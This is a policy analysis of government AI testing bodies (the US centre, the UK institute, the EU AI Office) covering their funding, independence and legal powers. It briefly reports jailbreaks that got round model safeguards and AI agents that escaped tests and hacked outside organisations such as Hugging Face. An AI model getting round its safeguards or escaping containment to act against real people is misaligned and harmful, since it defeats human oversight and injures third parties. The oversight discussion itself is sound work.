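The administration first cited a national security concern without saying what it was. The senators' letter mentions a later description of the concern as a "narrow jailbreak finding" but doesn't attribute it. Whether a jailbreak justifies switching off a model depends partly on how easily others could find the jailbreak, and partly on whether the jailbroken model is much more useful to an attacker than models already on sale. CAISI could have helped answer both questions.

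CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gives an idea of the second answer. It includes scores for Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April, with the filters around the model switched off. One test measures how far models get in turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both on general sale at the time. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved about 71% and Mythos Preview about 66%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

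An official with these figures could have argued that a jailbroken Mythos would give attackers something new for writing exploits, though perhaps not for every kind of hacking. But Mythos Preview was not one of the two restricted models, and the report came out 17 days after the controls ended. Its safeguard tests also included no Mythos model, so it can't show how serious the jailbreak was.

Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. One possible reason is that the decision was really about Anthropic. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, says the restrictions followed a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. If officials issued the order because of that dispute, no test result would have changed it. Another possible reason is that officials feared being blamed for an attack, so they acted hastily and looked at the technical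 details afterwards. The timing fits this second explanation well, since Fall's meetings apparently came after the shutdown and the controls lasted only 18 days.

A third possibility is that CAISI found the jailbreak, which would overturn Transformer's conclusion. CAISI's finding would then have set off the episode, even though its staff had no part in choosing the response. The senators didn't say in their letter who found the jailbreak, and it could also have been another agency, a company or the British institute. According to the peer who raised the matter in the House of Lords, the institute had found ways round the safeguards of both models before their launch.

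Transformer hedges its account of the tests with phrases such as "seems to have" and names no source for it. It cites two unnamed people on CAISI's current role. The one expert it quotes by name, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, discusses what Congress should do, not what happened in June. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has long paid for work on AI risks.

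The staff may have had more influence over how the restrictions ended. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms that suited the industry. Somebody also had to judge whether Anthropic had fixed the problem and which partners could safely have Mythos 5 back. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that specialists would have influence over such questions. Fall's meetings gave them an opportunity to use it, but no public document shows whether they did.

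The senators asked six officials, including Lutnick and Cairncross, to explain within 30 days what part CAISI and other agencies play in such decisions. Other requests have had little success. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October about the whole Commerce Department, which she said had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026).

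The White House has been just as reluctant to share documents about how it will test models in future. In September the administration settled a freedom of information lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had brought over the government's voluntary testing framework. But in November Cairncross's office refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

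### Money

Trump's officials have not obviously used the centre's budget to weaken it. The centre received $10m in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. A flat budget means less testing per model as the number of models grows, but the first of those budgets dates from the Biden administration, and Congress sets the amount.

The centre has a $10m loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said publicly in July that the centre could use more money. Jay Obernolte, a Republican on the House science committee, thinks it will eventually need about $100m a year.

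Published comparisons with Britain differ mostly because of the loan. At $1.30 to the pound, the British institute's £66m a year is worth about $86m. That is 5.7 times the American centre's money with half the loan included, which matches Transformer's "almost six times", and 8.6 times without the loan. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the ratio at about eight, so its reporter probably rounded or used a slightly different exchange rate. The ratio without the loan is better for comparing what the two governments have committed to pay every year, and the ratio with it is better for comparing what the two units can spend in 2026.

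The extra money probably helps the British institute find more weaknesses. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. But CAISI may have found weaknesses that it asked the companies to keep private, so the lists can't show how good its testers are.

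### Closer to the White House

The White House may have been involved in running the centre since the spring. According to CNA, a senior Commerce official told The Information in October 2026 that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage it jointly with him. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

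The same article reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who feared repercussions for current staff. The White House gave the AP a statement about Trump's AI policy but didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Both articles may describe the same arrangement, but no named official has confirmed its terms.

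The Associated Press quoted critics on the risk of political interference. One of them, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy for such powerful technology. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice saw a wider attempt to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, which pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

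The case for the move rests partly on how badly the old arrangement worked in June. The centre had expert staff and recent test results, and it belonged to the department that formally made the decision, but its director seems to have joined the discussions late. Officials who report directly to the White House may hear about a decision before it is made. An unnamed White House official also blamed poor coordination with Commerce. Some people hope the move will bring the centre more money as well.

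It is hard to predict which reading will prove right, because one of the centre's two bosses, Kratsios, has said it would benefit from more resources, while the other, Cairncross, reportedly silenced it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may matter more than either of them, because Trump gave him the job of coordinating AI policy in the same month. The centre could lose its independence without gaining much access if its leaders report to Kratsios and Cairncross while Clayton's task force makes the decisions.

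An informal arrangement also makes it unclear who is responsible. If someone removes a result from a report, Lutnick can say the centre takes its instructions from the White House, and the White House can say the centre belongs to Commerce.

The centre also needs a clearer job. In September Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what government testers are for if the largest companies also set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. The centre would gain some influence if the White House asked it to check what companies report under the pact, but a finding that embarrassed a company close to the president would test its independence.

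### Why the British institute seems to count for more

Like the US centre, the British institute has no legal powers, but ministers quote it and businesses hear its warnings. Burnham based his November speech on its directors' letter. The institute has more money than the US centre, works closer to the head of government, serves leaders who want its advice, and publishes under its own name. Each unit's history helps a little in judging how much each advantage matters, because some of the advantages changed while others stayed the same.

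Neither funding nor its place in government explains why the American centre became quieter. It had $10m in 2026, the same as in the fiscal year when it published tests of American models with the British institute, and it stayed inside NIST throughout. The British institute had influence before it moved closer to the prime minister. It was still part of the technology department in April 2026, when ministers warned business leaders about AI cyberattacks soon after it tested Mythos. It moved to the Cabinet Office three months later, which may have helped with the November letter.

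The leader's interest seems more important, although interest in AI is not enough. Trump's officials cared enough about Mythos to shut it down, and Trump has since created a task force, renamed the technology and met the heads of the largest AI companies. But he and his senior staff have shown less interest in what their own testers know. Burnham wanted a scientific basis for a policy he was about to announce, and the institute could supply one. Leaders may also pay more attention to a unit that does good work, so their interest could partly result from the institute's larger budget and staff.

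Permission to publish probably makes a testing unit harder to ignore. When the British institute publishes a finding, MPs can ask about it and ministers have to prepare an answer. The institute has published an account of an incident in one of its own cyber tests, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (AI Security Institute). But the institute belongs to a government department and publishes because ministers let it. The government published the November letter at Burnham's request. A prime minister who disliked the institute's findings could probably restrict its publications much as the White House reportedly restricted CAISI's, so permission to publish also depends partly on the leader's interest.

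The two units have also tried to influence decisions of very different difficulty. British ministers responded to the institute by writing to businesses, creating a committee and proposing an international agreement, none of which put a new duty on a frontier developer. The American decision in June switched off two of the world's most advanced models. The stakes were so high that cabinet members and company leaders fought over it, and a technical unit would have struggled to be heard in any government. Britain has never faced a comparable decision, because most of the developers are American. If ministers had to decide whether to block a British company's best model, the institute might be left out of the discussion too.

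Comparing two countries can't separate these four explanations, because Britain has the advantage on all of them and the decisions also differed. Comparing each unit with its own past is better, but several things changed at once. In Washington, Burns's removal, the executive order and the publication halt all came within about two months, after Mythos had alarmed the White House.

The new reporting lines could provide a better comparison if the centre keeps its $10m and its place in NIST. If its results then start to affect which models the administration restricts or how soon companies release them, closeness to the White House would look more important than money. But Trump set up his task force in the same few weeks, so any such change might be due to his greater concern about AI after the summer's incidents.

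## What a legal basis would change

The White House could remove the American centre's director and reportedly stop its publications because no statute prevented it. A statute can give a specialist unit five things: a permanent existence, a budget, a right to information and models, a right or duty to publish, and power to order a company to change or withdraw a model. People who want a unit "on a statutory footing" often don't specify which of these they mean.

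In 2026, a right of access would have given the British institute a claim to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch, and a duty to publish would have made the halt in Washington unlawful. Only a power to block could have stopped Anthropic from releasing models after the institute had reportedly found ways around their safeguards.

The table places the main units on this list as of early December 2026, with the American centre as it would be under H.R. 9363, the bill furthest along in Congress.

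| Unit | Existence in law | Budget in law | Right to information and models | Publication | Power to order or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | No fixed sum | Yes | No duty to publish test results | Yes, through the Commission |
| UK institute | No | No | No | Ministers decide | No |
| US centre today | No | Congress decides yearly | No | The administration decides | No |
| US centre under H.R. 9363 | For five years | Up to $20m a year | No | Director may publish | No |
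| South Korea's institute | A minister may run one | No fixed sum | No, but the ministry can investigate | No duty | No, but the ministry can order corrections |
| Japan's institute | No | No | No | No duty | No |

### What Brussels can demand

The EU AI Office is the only one of these units with strong powers over developers. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and other information. Under Article 92, it can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the developer has to provide access, including to source code on request. Article 93 covers remedies, from reducing a risk to taking the model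 off the European market.

A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9bn. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101, as the EU adopted it in 2024, applies the 3% ceiling to those failures too.

These powers legally belong to the Commission as a whole. The office's specialists can conclude that a company has broken the act, but the commissioners, who are mostly career politicians, have the final say on a fine.

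The office began using its powers within a month, sending two sets of formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It sent further questions in November.

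Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". There is no public sign that the office has yet tested a model under Article 92, ordered a company to restrict one, or fined anyone.

A fine could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and fined it two years later. A developer may replace its best model several times in that period. The AI Act offers a faster route by letting the Commission make a company's own promises legally binding and close the case.

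The office may not have enough people to use its powers often. In 2025 the Commission put the office's total staff at more than 125, but that included teams working on innovation and robotics. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. Until these are ready, the office will probably depend heavily on companies' documents and outside evaluators.

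Even with a legal right to information, a regulator can't get facts that a company doesn't have. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO that companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents had been doing. If a company withholds what it knows, whistleblowers can use the office's confidential reporting tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

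### Laws that leave the institute without powers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute but gives the legal powers to the science ministry. Under the Act, the minister "may" run an institute, so a later minister could probably close it without changing the law. The current institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute.

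Under the act, developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial sum for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The institute can shape an order only by persuading the ministry, so its staff still rely on informal influence.

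A country can pass a national AI law without giving its specialists any legal protection or powers, as Japan did in May 2025. Japan's law set up a headquarters, led by the prime minister, that includes every cabinet minister. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, which are supposed to cooperate, but the law has no fines. It doesn't mention Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in February 2024 inside an agency that promotes information technology.

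### The bills in Washington

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the American centre in law but give it no power over companies. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the centre inside NIST, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20m a year, twice its present budget. Congress would still have to vote the money separately. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June.

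Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100m and then withdrew it. He said it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop. Transformer gives another reason, that a House rule kept the bill from exceeding the appropriations committee's $20m ceiling. It also reports that the rule stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the House Science Committee lists this one as offered and withdrawn. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported more than $20m but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill, according to Roll Call (2026).

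The committee text would address some of the centre's 2026 problems. The director would have a place in every White House process on AI policy, which the centre seems to have lacked in June, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Access now depends on the president's goodwill. The bill would make it a right, but wouldn't oblige anyone to follow the director's advice.

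The protection against suppressing evaluations is weaker. The director "may" publish them, so an official could suppress one with the director's cooperation. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the text sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so the White House could still have removed Collin Burns after four days.

The confidentiality clause could even reduce the centre's influence on regulation. The centre could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal or state authority could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The clause might cover only the documents a company hands over. If it also covers what testers discover in a model the company has lent them, companies would have less to fear from sharing models, but the Commerce Department could not use a dangerous finding to restrict that model.

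House committees passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed a larger role for the centre in their June discussion draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Transformer, the draft would authorise $100m for the centre, move it out of NIST and have it license the organisations that audit developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also freeze state AI laws for three years. Most Democrats objected to the freeze, and the draft stalled.

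The two representatives' FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. A summary of the July version from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could request a fast hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. Under such a law, the administration would have had to defend its June action against Anthropic in a hearing, unless it relied on another ground, such as export control.

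In November, Trahan published a revised summary of the act, which would keep stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say the revised act would set no binding federal safety standards and compare it with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. It would also let the centre limit how fast a developer's models improve.

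These proposals differ in who would make the technical judgements. Under SAFE, government staff would test the models. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations for testing, so private auditors would gather much of the evidence, and officials would need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit. A weakness of SAFE is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although its emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

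Strong powers can also fail because of one clause. A bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the hack began inside a test. A specialist reading the draft might have quickly caught this gap.

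President Trump would have to sign any of these bills unless Congress overrode his veto, and he has resisted measures that could slow the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### British proposals

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. These changes would have given the institute some distance from ministers and a firmer right to see models. The government has not introduced a bill to do this.

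Other supporters want the institute to become a regulator. The LabourList article that complained about Labour's missing bill proposed a ban on the pursuit of superintelligence and suggested that the institute enforce it. The article also mentioned more than 100 parliamentarians who signed a statement supporting binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but they haven't necessarily endorsed the ban or the institute as regulator.

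A British right of access would be difficult to enforce because the White House has reportedly asked companies to let American authorities test new models first. A company facing both that request and a British legal demand could not satisfy both governments. Britain could threaten to keep the model off its market, but British businesses would then lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere could use.

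### Protection, access and their costs

The case for a statute is strongest on preventing ministers from suppressing findings and on securing access for testing. With a statute, a minister who wanted to suppress a finding would have to break the law openly or ask Parliament to change it. A legal right of access would make testing depend less on whether a company finds the testers useful. Legislators would also know whom to question if the law stated who makes decisions, whereas the American centre now answers informally to people outside its own department.

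A statute can't guarantee any of this. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law limiting the grounds for removing them. A government can also leave a unit's powers intact but cut its staff.

People who work with the present institutes would probably fear a loss of trust most. Developers have lent testers unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and they might lend less if the results could lead to a ban. H.R. 9363's confidentiality clause suggests that its drafters took this risk seriously. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), but the centre had no power over the company when it asked.

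The voluntary system has not secured dependable access either, as the British institute found in September. The FDA's reputation among drug companies suggests that a regulator with a veto can win cooperation if companies believe its judgements are competent. Limiting what a government may do with test results is a better response to the fear of losing trust than leaving access entirely to the companies.

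Hiring could slow if a unit had to follow ordinary civil service rules, but a statute can also create exceptions. H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside those rules and pay them as much as the vice president. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have allowed more. Conflicts of interest may be harder to solve than pay. A researcher on leave from a developer can advise a testing unit fairly safely, but hardly anyone would accept that researcher deciding whether to fine a rival. A unit with strong powers would therefore have to turn away some of the people who know the newest models best.

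Legal powers also bring lawsuits. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute how far the AI Act reaches. Some argue that it covers only models on the market, so it wouldn't apply to agents that escaped during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If a court disagrees with the official's reading, the office's first large case could fail on a legal point, however good its technical evidence is.

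Litigation has benefits too, since a judge can make an agency explain itself. The proposals differ on when the judge should be involved. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge before halting a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to involve more than $1bn in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic's version better protects companies from mistakes such as a hasty shutdown, but it protects the public less well if a dangerous model is spreading quickly.

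### Experts nobody elected

Critics of statutory units also object on democratic grounds, and better staffing or drafting can't remove that objection. How much risk to accept from a useful product is a political judgement, as it is with compute thresholds, and technical skill doesn't entitle anyone to make it for everyone else. If the law also protects the experts from dismissal, voters can't respond to bad decisions in the usual way, by electing someone who will replace the people responsible.

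The SAFE draft shows how large those decisions could be. A limit on how fast AI models improve could delay medical research, reduce the value of pensions and help Chinese developers catch up. Testers have no special knowledge of these subjects. They may also share mistaken beliefs, and, like the FDA's reviewers, they have a reason to be too cautious.

An elected legislature would grant the powers and could withdraw them, but repealing a law can take years, and a company can lose a market in weeks. A better safeguard is to separate the experts' findings from the decision about how to act. The law could require experts to publish what they found and how sure they are, while a minister decides what to do, gives reasons and answers to Parliament and the courts. FRONTIER's emergency orders come fairly close to this, since the commerce secretary has to make the decision and then defend it, but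 the secretary isn't elected either and answers mainly to the president.

Supporters can also reply that unelected experts already have power, and that private advice is harder to challenge than public advice. Nobody outside the negotiations can say who lowered the EU's compute threshold, but anyone can read the British directors' published letter and compare it with how Burnham interpreted it. A duty to record and publish advice would make experts more prominent, but it would also give their opponents specific advice to challenge.

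This reply has limits, because officials who know the public will read their advice may write less frankly and raise their doubts by phone instead. Publication also puts pressure on ministers. A minister who ignores a public warning before a disaster will probably lose their job, but may face no consequences for following a mistaken one. Jacqui Smith overruled her drug advisers in public, but she was choosing the stricter option. A minister who wanted to release a model that experts had called dangerous would find it much harder to overrule them, even with the full legal right to do so.

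The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting a testing unit block models by itself, but a fairly weak one against a duty to publish. Ministers would lose some freedom in practice, but voters would at least know what advice ministers had received. A unit could reduce the pressure on ministers by publishing its past forecasts alongside the outcomes, so that a minister with good reason to doubt a warning could cite the unit's record.

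### Powers in reserve

So far, formal powers seem to add to informal influence. Before its powers began, the AI Office was already holding technical talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and expects them to intensify, with formal powers for cases where they fail. The August requests fit this description, because more than 30 of them went to companies that had stayed out of the talks. Developers have more reason to answer informal questions when they know a legal demand may follow.

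The specialists also need influence inside the Commission. They can recommend proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, but Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and commissioners may worry about his response. A specialist who is sure that a company broke the act still has to persuade people who are thinking about trade. If the Commission delays the cases until January or later, outsiders won't easily know whether the evidence was weak or the politics were difficult.

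Formal powers are most likely to displace informal influence in conversations between testers and engineers. Developers can now discuss a flaw with British testers without legal consequences. If an engineer's candid remark could later be used to justify a fine, the company may send a lawyer to the meeting instead. The AI Office could check for this by comparing how often developers report flaws unprompted in the months before and after its first fine.
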